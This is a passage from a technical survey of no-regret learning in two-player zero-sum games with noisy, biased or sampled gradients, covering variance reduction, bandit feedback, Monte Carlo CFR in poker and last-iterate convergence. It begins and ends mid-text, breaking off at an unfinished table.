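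with a random component i. The mean of this estimate is F(z), as it should be. If every Fᵢ changes by at most L per unit of distance, its expected squared error is at most L²‖z − s‖². The noise is now proportional to how far play has moved since the snapshot, and negative movement terms can absorb noise of that kind. The 1/T rate therefore returns.

With suitable step sizes and snapshots, methods of this type reach a gap of ε after on the order of n + √n·L/ε component gradients. Exact gradients throughout take nL/ε, and single random components take L/ε + σ²/ε². For n = 10,000, L = 10 and σ = 1, again without constants:

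| Target gap | Exact gradients | Variance reduction | Single components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 million | 110,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 billion | 10 million | 100 million |

Variance reduction saves computation when the solution must be highly accurate. For a rough solution, plain sampling finishes before these savings make up for the computation spent on the first few snapshots. If the payoff is an expectation over an unlimited stream of data, an exact snapshot cannot be computed, so the method does not apply.

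### Strong convexity

Curvature speeds up learning with or without noise. In *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games*, Abernethy, Lai and colleagues (2018) prove that no-regret learners with exact gradients can shrink the gap exponentially in T if the game is smooth and strongly convex-concave. The method weights each round according to the size of its gradients.

Noisy gradients rule out an exponential rate, but a rate better than 1/√T is still possible. With steps proportional to 1/(λt), where λ is the strong convexity constant, the expected regret against a fixed comparator is of order (log T)/λ times the expected squared size of the noisy gradients. Taking the maximum over all comparators does not change this order. For a comparator at distance d from the equilibrium, the total noise can add about σ√T·d to the regret, but curvature subtracts about λTd²/4, so the net increase never exceeds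 σ²/λ. The expected gap is therefore of order (log T)/(λT).

This rate is the best possible up to the logarithmic factor. Minimising (λ/2)(x − θ)² from T noisy gradients amounts to estimating the unknown θ from T noisy observations, so the expected error in the payoff cannot in general fall below σ²/(2λT).

For σ = 1 and a decision set of size about 1, curvature improves the bound from 1/√T to 1/(λT) only if λ exceeds 1/√T. Over 10,000 rounds that threshold is 0.01, so a curvature of λ = 0.001 does not improve the bound.

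### Noise that vanishes at equilibrium

The lower bound of order σ/√T assumes that the noise is the same size everywhere. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this additive noise from multiplicative noise, whose size is proportional to the gradient. Multiplicative noise arises when players update randomly chosen coordinates, or when a measuring instrument has a percentage error. Because the players can choose any real vectors, the gradient is zero at an equilibrium, so multiplicative noise disappears there.

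One test case is f(x,y) = xy with x and y unconstrained, where each round's gradients come from either 3xy or −xy with equal probability. The gradients are correct on average, but the error in each round is twice the size of the true gradient. Optimistic gradient descent converges on this game with exact gradients but diverges with these noisy ones, whether the step size is constant or decreasing. The method uses the last gradient to predict the next one, and the prediction is poor because successive gradients resemble each other only on average.

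The remedy is to use two step sizes, a large one γ for the forecast and a small one η for the update:

xₜ = rₜ₋₁ − γgₜ₋₁, rₜ = rₜ₋₁ − ηgₜ.

A calculation for mirror-prox with two fresh samples per round shows why this works. In the test case, one round multiplies the expected squared distance from the equilibrium by

1 − 2ηγ + 5η² + 25η²γ².

The term −2ηγ pulls play towards the equilibrium. Noise raises the last two coefficients from 1 each to 5 and 25. If γ = η = 0.05, the factor is 1.008 and play drifts away from the equilibrium. If γ = 0.5 and η = 0.05, the factor is 0.978 and play moves towards it. Increasing the forecast step γ strengthens the pull proportionally but leaves the 5η² from the noisy update unchanged.

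Hsieh and colleagues prove that, with suitable constant steps, each player's expected regret stays bounded under purely multiplicative noise. Under additive noise, the same scheme with decreasing steps has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. A variant called OptDA+, which gives equal weight to all past gradients, removes these factors and lets players use different step sizes. Its regret is also of order √T against an arbitrary opponent if the gradients are bounded and γ shrinks as fast as η.

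A fully adaptive version requires no knowledge of the game or the noise, but the user must choose a number q between 0 and 1/4. Against an arbitrary opponent, the regret is of order T^(1/2 + q), so a smaller q is better. Under multiplicative noise, the regret bound is constant in T but grows like exp(1/(2q)) as q shrinks. This factor is about 7 for q = 1/4 and about 22,000 for q = 0.05. Hsieh and colleagues do not know whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

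These theorems bound the expected regret for each fixed comparator, so they do not directly bound the duality gap. For constant steps and multiplicative noise, Hsieh and colleagues also prove that the sum of the expected squared gradients over an infinite run is finite. The expected squared length of the total noise S is at most a constant multiple of that sum, so it is also bounded. Extending the regret bound to all comparators in a ball of radius r therefore adds at most a constant times r, and the gap restricted to that ball still shrinks like 1/T.

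Even a small additive component eventually ends this. The condition can also fail when decision sets are bounded, because the gradient need not be zero at an equilibrium on the boundary, so noise proportional to the gradient can persist there. Hsieh and colleagues left bounded sets to later work.

### Biased gradients

The term 2μΩ in the theorem of Juditsky and colleagues does not depend on T, because a bias pushes in the same direction in every round. In the proof, a bias of size μ contributes at most μ times the distance between play and the auxiliary sequence in each round, and that distance is at most 2Ω.

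Suppose that in the running example each player's gradient is too large by 0.05 on average. The players then behave exactly as if the payoff were xy + 0.05x + 0.05y, with the maximiser's gradient x + 0.05 and the minimiser's y + 0.05. Average play converges to the equilibrium of that game, (−0.05, −0.05), where the true gap is 0.1. The theorem allows for an error of up to 0.2, since μ = 0.07 and Ω = √2.

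More rounds and larger batches reduce the error from noise but not the error from bias. Ignoring constants, bias dominates after about (σ/μ)² rounds, which is 400 for σ = 1 and μ = 0.05. After that, it is more useful to fix the source of the bias, such as a clipping threshold that is too low or a sample used twice. If the bias is μₜ in round t, the bias term becomes 2Ω times the average of the μₜ. A bias of 1/√t therefore adds at most 4Ω/√T, which leaves the order of the error unchanged.

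Mirror-prox uses two gradients per round. The proof uses the mean of the error only for the second, which is taken at the trial point and used for the real step. For the first, which produces the trial point, only the expected squared error matters, and the bound multiplies it by η. With η of order 1/√T, this term vanishes as T grows, so the trial step can use a biased gradient that is faster to compute.

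## Estimating gradients from sampled play

In games, gradient noise often comes from sampling. A player may see only the action the opponent happened to take, or a program may read only part of a game too large to process in full. The estimator determines the noise constants in the bounds and how much computation each round takes.

### One row and one column

In a matrix game with an n × m payoff matrix M, the minimiser's gradient is My, the average of M's columns weighted by the maximiser's mixed strategy y. Nemirovski and colleagues replace it with a single column Mⱼ, drawn with probability yⱼ. The expected value of this estimate is Σ yⱼMⱼ = My, so it is unbiased. They estimate the maximiser's gradient in the same way, using one row drawn from the minimiser's mixed strategy x.

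If every entry of M has absolute value at most B, the error in each entry of the estimate has absolute value at most 2B and variance at most B². The constant in the auxiliary-sequence bound, written M∗ to distinguish it from the matrix M, becomes B√(2 ln n + 2 ln m). With 100 actions per player and B = 1, this gives the earlier bound of 19.2/√T.

The noise also depends on how much the opponent mixes. If y is a pure strategy, the sampled column is always the same and the gradient estimate has no error. In matching pennies, which is equivalent to the running example, the minimiser receives 1 or −1 with mean y, so the variance is 1 − y². Gradient descent from (0,0) then has an expected gap of at most 4/√T. This bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.1 after 1,600 rounds, four times as many as with exact gradients from the same start.

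Replacing the opponent's choice with a random action that has the same mean relies on the payoff being linear in that choice. For example, the function f(x,y) = −xy², with x in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 1], is convex-concave, and the minimiser's gradient is −y². If a program samples 1 or −1 with mean y, its gradient estimate is always −1, which is wrong unless |y| = 1.

### The cost of a round

For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, computing both players' exact gradients takes 200 million multiplications. Estimating them from one sampled pair of actions requires only 20,000 entries of the matrix, and updating the strategies takes a similar number of operations.

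Sampling requires more rounds, so whether it reduces total computation depends on the target accuracy. Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski (2011), in *ℓ1 Minimization via Randomized First Order Algorithms*, compare exact and sampled gradients on a signal-recovery problem written as a bilinear game with an m × n matrix. To reach relative accuracy ν, exact gradients take on the order of mn/ν operations and sampled gradients (m + n)/ν², up to logarithms. With m = n = 10,000 and ν = 0.01, these formulas give 10 billion operations for exact gradients and 200 million for sampled ones. Exact gradients take fewer operations only when ν is below 0.0002.

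For a fixed accuracy and a large enough matrix, a sampling algorithm reads only a tiny fraction of the entries. Nemirovski and colleagues credit Grigoriadis and Khachiyan with discovering this in 1995, and add that randomness is essential. In the worst case, they note, a deterministic algorithm with relative accuracy 0.1 or better must look at a number of rows or columns proportional to n.

### Averaging the draws

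The players can also average the actions they drew instead of the strategies they drew them from. Let x̂ and ŷ be the frequencies with which the minimiser drew each row i and the maximiser each column j. If both run multiplicative weights on the rows and columns they see, with entries in [0, 1], the ordinary regret bounds hold on every run for the sequence of drawn actions. Adding them gives

gap(x̂, ŷ) ≤ [√(ln n / 2) + √(ln m / 2)]/√T + (1/T) Σ dₜ.

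Here dₜ is the expected payoff of the drawn row against yₜ, minus the expected payoff of xₜ against the drawn column. Both terms have mean xₜᵀMyₜ given the past, so dₜ is a martingale difference. Since dₜ contains no comparator, this proof needs no auxiliary sequence. The gradients are exact for the actions drawn, and the only randomness is in the draws.

With 100 actions per player, the expected gap of the action frequencies is at most 3.03/√T, the same bound as for average play with exact gradients. About 3,700 rounds guarantee an expected gap of at most 0.05, and about 10,700 rounds guarantee a gap that small with 99 per cent confidence. The high-confidence bound of Nemirovski and colleagues for averaged strategies requires about 189,000 rounds in the same game.

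The frequencies are also easier to check. Mŷ is the average of the columns the program has already read, so the program can compute the exact gap of (x̂, ŷ) from running totals of rows and columns, without a matrix product. Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski describe a check of this kind, which takes little computation, as the advantage of their sampling scheme over earlier ones.

### The 2009 experiment

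Nemirovski and colleagues tested sampled gradients on two families of 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. In one, the entry in row i and column j is a power of (i + j − 1)/(2n − 1), and in the other it is a power of (|i − j| + 1)/(2n − 1). They used the powers 2, 1 and 0.5, and ran each experiment 100 times. The table gives the mean gap for power 1, with running times in seconds on the hardware of the time. The published table mislabels the two families. Its starting gaps match the formulas only when the names are swapped, so the table here swaps them.

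| Matrix | Geometry | Start | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | Time for 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum, i + j | entropy | 0.500 | 0.0127 | 0.0026 | 0.0017 | 13.8 |
| sum, i + j | Euclidean | 0.500 | 0.0102 | 0.0033 | 0.0026 | 36.7 |
| difference, \|i − j\| | entropy | 0.125 | 0.0368 | 0.0115 | 0.0084 | 11.7 |
| difference, \|i − j\| | Euclidean | 0.125 | 0.0377 | 0.0125 | 0.0089 | 36.3 |

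Computing one exact gradient for both players took 10 to 35 seconds, about as long as 2,000 sampled steps of the entropy method. The Euclidean method had the smaller gap on four of the six matrices after 100 steps, but the entropy method had the smaller gap on all six after 2,000 steps and took less than half the time.

The gaps were far smaller than the theory guarantees. After 2,000 steps with entropy, they were 30 to 420 times smaller than the bound on the expected gap, and for every matrix that bound was still larger than the starting gap. The gaps may have been so small partly because some of these games have unusually little sampling noise. The sum matrices have an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the noise fades as play approaches it, and the gap after 2,000 entropy steps varied by less than 2 per cent from run to run. In the difference games the maximiser has to mix strategies,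 and the gap varied by 13 to 21 per cent.

### Seeing only one's own payoff

A player who sees a whole column must know the matrix or be told what every other action would have earned. With bandit feedback, the player learns only the payoff rₜ of the action iₜ it took. The usual estimate of the gradient is

ĝᵢ = rₜ/xᵢ if i = iₜ, and 0 otherwise.

The estimate ĝᵢ uses importance weighting. It equals the observed loss divided by xᵢ when the player takes action i, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by xᵢ compensates for how rarely the action is played. The player takes action i with probability xᵢ, so the expected value of ĝᵢ is xᵢ·(My)ᵢ/xᵢ = (My)ᵢ. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected square of ĝᵢ is at most 1/xᵢ, with equality when the loss is always 1. For example, if an action has probability 0.01 and loss 1, its estimate is 100 about once in a hundred rounds and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance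 of 99.

The expected regret against a fixed comparator remains sublinear in T because the player rarely takes the actions whose estimates are noisy. For non-negative losses, multiplicative weights has a sharper regret bound, (ln n)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ xₜ,ᵢĝₜ,ᵢ². The factor xₜ,ᵢ cancels the 1/xₜ,ᵢ in the expected square, so each round adds at most n to the double sum in expectation. With the best step size, the expected regret is at most √(2nT ln n). For 100 actions this is 20 times the bound with exact gradients, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes 400 times as many rounds.

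This guarantee is only pointwise. In a proof that covers every comparator, the auxiliary learner has its own probabilities qᵢ, and the corresponding sum contains qᵢ/xᵢ. This ratio can be arbitrarily large when the player's probability xᵢ is close to zero and qᵢ is not.

### Forced exploration and implicit bias

One remedy is to make the player explore by choosing a uniformly random action with probability γ. Every action then has probability at least γ/n, so the variance of each estimate is at most n/γ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, exploration adds at most γ to the average error and the accumulated noise adds √(n/(γT)). Choosing γ to make these terms equal gives an error of (n/T)^(1/3). With 100 actions and a million rounds, that is about 0.046, whereas √(n/T) would be 0.01.

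*Explore no more* (2015) obtains the better rate without forced exploration. Its algorithm, EXP3-IX, adds γ to the denominator of the estimate, giving g̃ᵢ = rₜ/(xᵢ + γ) for the action taken. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes this as "merely pretending to explore". Unlike forced exploration, this implicit exploration biases the estimate rather than the choice of action.

The bias is downwards, which limits how far the estimates can overstate an action's loss:

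1. For losses in [0, 1], the inequality z/(1 + z/2) ≤ ln(1 + z) gives exp(2γg̃ᵢ) ≤ 1 + 2γĝᵢ.
2. Since ĝᵢ is unbiased, the expected value of the right-hand side is 1 + 2γℓᵢ ≤ exp(2γℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the true loss of action i against the opponent's move.
3. Multiplying over the rounds and applying Markov's inequality shows that the total estimated loss of action i exceeds its true total by more than ln(n/δ)/(2γ) with probability at most δ/n.
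4. A union bound over the n actions covers all of them with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability xᵢ has dropped out, so the limit holds however rarely the player takes the action. The downward bias costs at most γn per round on average. With η = 2γ and the best choice of η, the regret against every action is at most

2√(nT ln(n²/δ)) + ln(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This regret compares the payoffs of the actions taken. Adding the two players' bounds therefore bounds the gap of their action frequencies.

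With 100 actions per player, reaching a gap of 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 9.7 million rounds, roughly 900 times as many as when each player sees a whole row or column. A player should therefore use the payoffs of the actions it did not take whenever it can observe or compute them.

### The best payoff-only results

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* that standard algorithms achieve a rate of √((n + m)/T) for average play, up to logarithms. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, but easier games allow faster learning. If both players use Tsallis-INF, which replaces entropy with −2 Σ √xᵢ, each player's regret is of order c₁ log T + √(c₂T), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. One version of c₂ is the total number of actions the two players use at equilibrium,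 minus 2. If each player has 100 actions but uses only two at equilibrium, c₂ is 2. If the only equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies, c₂ is 0 and the regret grows only like log T.

These regrets are pointwise, in expectation. Ito and colleagues divide their sum by T to get the duality gap of (E[x̄], E[ȳ]), the output averaged over all possible runs. This does not bound the expected gap of a single run. If the game has a unique pure equilibrium, however, the expected regret against it limits how often the players take any other action, so the expected gap of a run's average play is also of order (log T)/T. The constant then has an extra factor of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest loss from a unilateral deviation.

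*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states a bound for Tsallis-INF against an arbitrary opponent that amounts to 4√(nT) + 1 when losses lie in [0, 1]. This bound avoids the logarithm in √(2nT ln n) but has a larger constant, so it is smaller only when there are more than about 3,000 actions.

Some recent results with much smaller bounds measure a different quantity. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves that a player who also sees the opponent's actions can keep its Nash regret to order log² T in every finite matrix game, against any opponent. Nash regret is how far a player's total payoff falls short of T times the game's value to that player. In a zero-sum game, one player's shortfall is the other's surplus, so the two Nash regrets always add up to zero and therefore cannot bound the duality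 gap.

The 1/√T rate also applies only to the players' average strategies. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) describes this rate as optimal for regret-based methods. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2026) show that the players' current strategies can converge no faster than T^(−1/4) when the players learn without communicating.

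### Sampling a game tree

Poker combines both kinds of estimate. Its game tree branches at every decision and every card deal, and a player cannot tell apart positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. A group of such positions is called an information set. Counterfactual regret minimisation runs a separate learner at each information set. The value of an action is the payoff it would earn there, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to that point. Computing these values exactly requires visiting the whole tree.

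Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (MCCFR), which Lanctot and co-authors introduced in 2009, visits only part of the game tree. In external sampling, the program updates one player at a time, following every action of that player but drawing a single action wherever the opponent or chance moves. This is the equivalent, in a game tree, of drawing one column of a payoff matrix. A strategy can be written as a vector of the probabilities of each sequence of the player's own actions, and the payoff is linear in that vector. Drawing a pure strategy for the opponent therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The payoffs in the sampled game stay within the original payoff range Δ, so the estimated payoff can vary by no more than Δ over the player's strategies.

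Outcome sampling follows a single path from the root to the end of the game and divides the payoff by the probability that the sampling strategy takes the player's own actions along that path. It is the tree version of bandit feedback. If the player makes ten decisions on the path and chooses between two actions with equal probability each time, the division multiplies the payoff by 1,024. As *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes, the sampling probability typically falls exponentially with depth, so the variance is high.

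Farina and colleagues reduce this problem with a balanced sampling strategy, which gives each of a player's n sequences a probability of at least 1/n. The constant in the noise term is still about 24,000Δ in Leduc13, a small poker game with 13 ranks and 6,007 sequences per player, compared with 4Δ for external sampling. By these bounds, outcome sampling needs 36 million times as many rounds to reduce the noise term to the same size. A complete traversal of the tree visits only 166,336 nodes, so the bounds give no reason to use outcome sampling in this game.

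### Any learner, any unbiased estimator

Farina and colleagues separate MCCFR, which earlier analyses treated as a single algorithm, into a learner that accepts any sequence of gradients and an estimator that supplies them. Their Proposition 1 holds for any such learner and any unbiased estimator.

The separation also improves the dependence on the allowed failure probability p. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the older regret bound for external sampling as

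(1 + √(2/p))·|I|·Δ√(AT),

where |I| is the number of the player's information sets and A the number of actions at each. The factor in front is 15 for p = 0.01 and 1,415 for p = 10⁻⁶. In the new analysis, failure probability enters only through a separate term proportional to √(ln(1/p)), which rises from 2.1 to 3.7 over the same range.

Farina and colleagues used the framework to test mirror descent and follow the regularised leader (FTRL) against MCCFR with regret matching. FTRL computes each play afresh from the sum of all past gradients. The test games were Leduc13, the card game Goofspiel, two versions of a pursuit game called Search, and Battleship, whose tree has 732,607 nodes. Each run could visit as many nodes as 50 full traversals of that game's tree.

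With external sampling and 50 runs per game, FTRL was clearly better than MCCFR in Battleship and the smaller Search game, slightly better in Leduc13 and the larger Search game, and slightly worse in Goofspiel. Mirror descent did well in Battleship but was much worse than MCCFR in Goofspiel and Leduc13. The outcome-sampling experiments averaged 100 samples per gradient and used only 10 runs per game. MCCFR clearly performed best in Goofspiel and the larger Search game, while FTRL eventually overtook it in Leduc13.

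The comparison is somewhat biased toward FTRL and mirror descent. Farina and colleagues tried four step sizes for these methods, from 0.1 to 100, and plotted the best one for each game, whereas MCCFR has no step size to tune. In most games where FTRL or mirror descent beat MCCFR, the method won only at its best step size.

### Covering every strategy in a large tree

A union bound extends the 2020 bound to every comparator, replacing ln(1/p) with ln(N/p), where N is the number of pure strategies. N is at most the product of the numbers of actions at the player's information sets. In Leduc13 these numbers add up to 6,006. Whole numbers with sum s have a product of at most 3^(s/3), so ln N is at most 2,200.

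For p = 0.01, the logarithm rises from 4.6 in the pointwise formula to about 2,204 in the uniform one. This makes the noise term up to 22 times as large, and offsetting the increase takes up to 480 times as many rounds. With external sampling, reducing the noise term to 1 per cent of the payoff range takes 1.5 million rounds under the pointwise formula and about 700 million under the uniform one. In Battleship, the player with more sequences has 253,940, and the same calculation multiplies the number of rounds for that player by up to 20,000.

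The effect on the complete guarantee can be much smaller, because the bound also includes the learner's own regret. With at most three actions per decision, each Leduc13 player has at least 2,002 information sets, and the standard regret bound for counterfactual regret minimisation is at least 3,470Δ√T. Covering every strategy raises the noise term from 6Δ√T to 133Δ√T, which increases the total by less than 4 per cent.

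The union bound matters more for a learner with a much smaller regret bound. If that learner uses mirror descent, an auxiliary sequence with the same distance function works better because it requires no union bound over pure strategies.

### Less noise from the same number of samples

A baseline reduces the variance of importance weighting without adding bias. The player predicts a payoff bᵢ for each action before drawing one, then estimates bᵢ + (rₜ − bᵢ)/xᵢ for the action taken and bᵢ for the others. The estimate is unbiased for any prediction, and only the prediction error is divided by xᵢ, the probability of the action taken, which may be small. VR-MCCFR (Schmid et al., 2019) learns such baselines during the run.

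*Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) replaces independent card draws with correlated ones. Independent draws can repeat some deals and miss others for a long time. The new sampler gives each chance node a random starting point between 0 and 1, adds 0.618… (the golden ratio minus 1) at every visit, keeps the fractional part, and converts it to a card. Each draw on its own still has the correct distribution. After N visits to a node, the card frequencies differ from the true probabilities by order (log N)/N, compared with 1/√N for independent draws.

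In standard Leduc poker, this reduced exploitability (how much a best-responding opponent could gain) by 25 per cent. The reductions ranged from 19 to 34 per cent across three deck sizes. Li and colleagues found no significant improvement in Liar's Dice, in a reduced version of hold'em, or in four endgames from the poker program Libratus.

The earlier proofs require the error to have mean zero given the past. This sampler violates that condition because, after a few visits to a node, the past draws nearly determine the next one. Li and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased if the sequence of strategies does not depend on the draws, but a learning player's strategies do depend on them. They prove the standard 1/√T guarantee only for a variant that picks new starting points before every traversal, and that variant loses the even spread across rounds that motivated the method.

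## When current play, and not its average, must converge

A regret bound covers a whole run, so players can satisfy it while being far from equilibrium in every round. On f(x,y) = xy without constraints, simultaneous gradient steps of size η move the players from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The cross terms cancel, so each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². Over 1,000 rounds with η = 0.1, this produces the 145-fold growth in distance noted earlier. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it, even though average play can be close to equilibrium. After 1,000 rounds with η = 1/√1,000, average play is about 2 per cent as far from equilibrium as the starting point.

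Projection onto the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] keeps the distance from the equilibrium bounded, but play still does not converge. Once the distance reaches 1, it cannot fall below 1, because a step inside the square increases it and a projected step ends on an edge, where one coordinate is 1 or −1. From (0.5, 0.5) with η = 0.05, play reaches distance 1 after about 280 rounds, and the gap |x| + |y| is at least 1 from then on.

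### Cycling in matrix games

Other learners behave similarly. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study the follow-the-regularised-leader family, which includes multiplicative weights, in the limit of infinitely small steps. If a matrix game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different regularisers.

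The proof combines two facts. The dynamics preserve volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a region of starting points cannot contract to a single point. A measure of distance from the equilibrium also stays constant, so no run can escape to infinity. For xy that measure is x² + y², whose rate of change is 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. A theorem of Poincaré then implies that the runs keep returning close to where they started. With steps of finite size, the runs also drift outward as they cycle.

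All of this happens even though each player's total regret in these dynamics stays below a constant whatever the opponent does, which is better than any learner can guarantee in discrete rounds. If no equilibrium uses every action, play drops the actions that no equilibrium uses and keeps moving among the rest. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, it can settle only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which both players use pure strategies.

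### When the average will not do

Averaging is easy for a strategy stored as a table of probabilities. But averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally average their action probabilities, and Fiegel and colleagues note that it is unclear how to compute the average strategy. A program can instead store its past networks and draw one at random before each game, which gives the same expected payoff as the average strategy but requires keeping many networks. Outside convex-concave games, the argument for averaging fails because Jensen's inequality no longer applies. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020) give this as a reason to study current play in generative adversarial networks in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*.

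Sometimes the plays themselves matter. A company that sets a price every day earns money from today's price, not from the average of its past prices. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, measure this by dynamic regret, which compares each round's payoff with the payoff of the best reply in that round. If the gap of current play is at most C/t in every round t, a player's dynamic regret over T rounds is at most C(1 + ln T).

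The guarantee means little unless it holds in every round. If it only had to hold in round T, the players could run any no-regret learner for T − 1 rounds and then play the average of their earlier strategies, as Cai and colleagues point out.

Some results bound the mean gap over all rounds, or the smallest gap so far. A learner that occasionally tries a bad action can do well by both measures and still fail to converge. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) shows that, with exact gradients, the smallest gap of a regret-matching variant is at most of order 1/√T. This bound is enough for a user who can compute the gap in each round and keep the pair with the smallest one.

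### A step that turns inwards

At any point of the game xy, the plain joint step is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so it ends farther away. Extragradient instead uses the gradient at a trial point, which leads slightly inwards. Each round then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a factor of 145 over 1,000 rounds, while plain steps increase it by the same factor. Optimistic updates, which use the last gradient as a forecast, turn the step inwards in a similar way.

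In other games with exact gradients, the gap of current play shrinks at a rate of 1/√T under both methods, and Cai and colleagues report that this rate is tight for them. Versions that also pull play towards its starting point, with a weight that fades over time, reach 1/T. Optimism alone does not always make current play converge quickly. The average play of optimistic Hedge has a gap of order 1/T, but its current play can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the game.

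### Why noise undoes the effect

Suppose the minimiser's gradient in xy carries an error of variance σ². If D is the expected squared distance before a round of extragradient, Hsieh and colleagues show that the distance after it is

(1 − η² + η⁴)D + (1 + η²)η²σ².

The inward pull and the noise are both of order η². With a constant step size, D settles at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), which is slightly more than σ² however small the steps are, so play keeps moving around the equilibrium at a distance of about σ. The 2020 paper proves that D stays away from zero under every step-size schedule, including decreasing ones, and for every positive noise level.

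The table shows where D settles for σ = 1 with this method and with two others.

| Game and method | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| xy, extragradient with one step size | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| xy, extragradient with trial step 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| xy + x²/2 − y²/2, plain gradient steps | 0.056 | 0.005 |

In the bottom row, where the game is strongly convex-concave, the curvature of the payoff creates a pull of order η toward equilibrium, while the noise is still of order η². Smaller steps therefore bring play closer to equilibrium, and steps proportional to 1/t, with a large enough constant, are enough to make D shrink like 1/t.

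In the middle row, the players use the separate step sizes described earlier for multiplicative noise, a large γ for the trial step and a small η for the update. Separating the step sizes also helps against additive noise, because lowering η alone reduces the noise faster than the pull. For steps γₜ = t^(−a) and ηₜ = t^(−b), Hsieh and colleagues prove that D tends to zero on xy if b > a ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 1. In unconstrained bilinear games, suitable steps achieve D of order 1/t.

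Hsieh and colleagues (2022), who adapted separate step sizes to optimistic gradient descent, also proved that current play converges under additive noise with only one gradient per round. They left open whether the same holds for OptDA+, the variant with the better regret bound.

### Regularisation that fades

Players can also supply the missing curvature by adding (τ/2)‖x‖² − (τ/2)‖y‖² to the payoff, but this moves the equilibrium. For f(x,y) = (x − 0.5)y on the square, τ = 0.1 moves it from (0.5, 0) to about (0.495, −0.050), where the gap in the original game is 0.03. To reach the true equilibrium, the players have to remove the regularisation, but slowly enough for its pull to outweigh the noise.

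*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* sketches the calculation for gradient descent without constraints. Let τₜ = t^(−a) and ηₜ = t^(−(1 − a)), up to constants, so the pull ηₜτₜ is of order 1/t. If the product fell faster than that, the influence of the starting point would not vanish. With a pull of order 1/t, noise accumulates over about t rounds, each of which adds order ηₜ² to the squared error. The noise therefore contributes √(tηₜ²) = t^(a − 1/2) to the error, and the regularisation contributes t^(−a). These are equal at a = 1/4, where the error is of order t^(−1/4).

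The sketch measures the error by the size of the regularised gradient rather than the distance to the regularised equilibrium, which moves as τ falls. In 2025 Fiegel and colleagues could not prove convergence with a fading entropy regulariser, because the regularised equilibrium can approach the true equilibrium too slowly when the latter lies on the boundary of the simplex.

They instead fixed τ for a known number of rounds T. With n actions for one player, m for the other and losses in [0, 1], the root-mean-square gap in the final round is at most

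3√2·((n + m)/T)^(1/4)·√(ln(nm)),

even if the players see only the payoffs of the actions they drew. For 100 actions each, reducing this bound to 0.05 takes about 880 billion rounds. The earlier guarantee for action frequencies needed 9.7 million for the same gap with 99 per cent confidence.

The 2026 paper removes the need to know T by using the log barrier, −Σ ln xᵢ, as the regulariser. Importance weighting divides by the action's probability xᵢ, so its estimates have no upper limit. The norm associated with the log barrier multiplies an error in action i by xᵢ, which cancels the division and keeps the estimate bounded in this norm on every run. A martingale argument then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of current play is of order t^(−1/4)·ln(t/δ) at every round t. The paper does not compute the constants, which are expected to be large in theory but reasonable in practice.

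### What payoffs alone allow

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) gave the first convergence rates for current play when players see only payoffs, T^(−1/8) with high probability and T^(−1/6) in expectation. It also cites a result that current play does not converge under this feedback for certain algorithms with optimal regret of order √T.

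Later rates depend on what the players observe. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that players observe the exact payoff of the strategies they chose. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they observe the opponent's action as well as a payoff. The table omits logarithmic factors.

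| Result | Each player observes | Players share | Gap of current play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | payoff of the drawn actions | nothing | T^(−1/5), high probability |
| Fiegel and colleagues, explore or exploit | payoff of the drawn actions | one random number | T^(−1/3), in expectation |
| *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* | payoff of the drawn actions | nothing | T^(−1/4), high probability |
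| Maiti and colleagues | exact payoff of the chosen strategies | nothing | T^(−1/4), high probability |
| Hait and colleagues | payoff and opponent's action | nothing | T^(−1/2), high probability |

The lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues explains why seeing the opponent's action makes such a difference. It uses a game in which the players do not know a small number ε, positive or negative. The minimiser's expected losses are:

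| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
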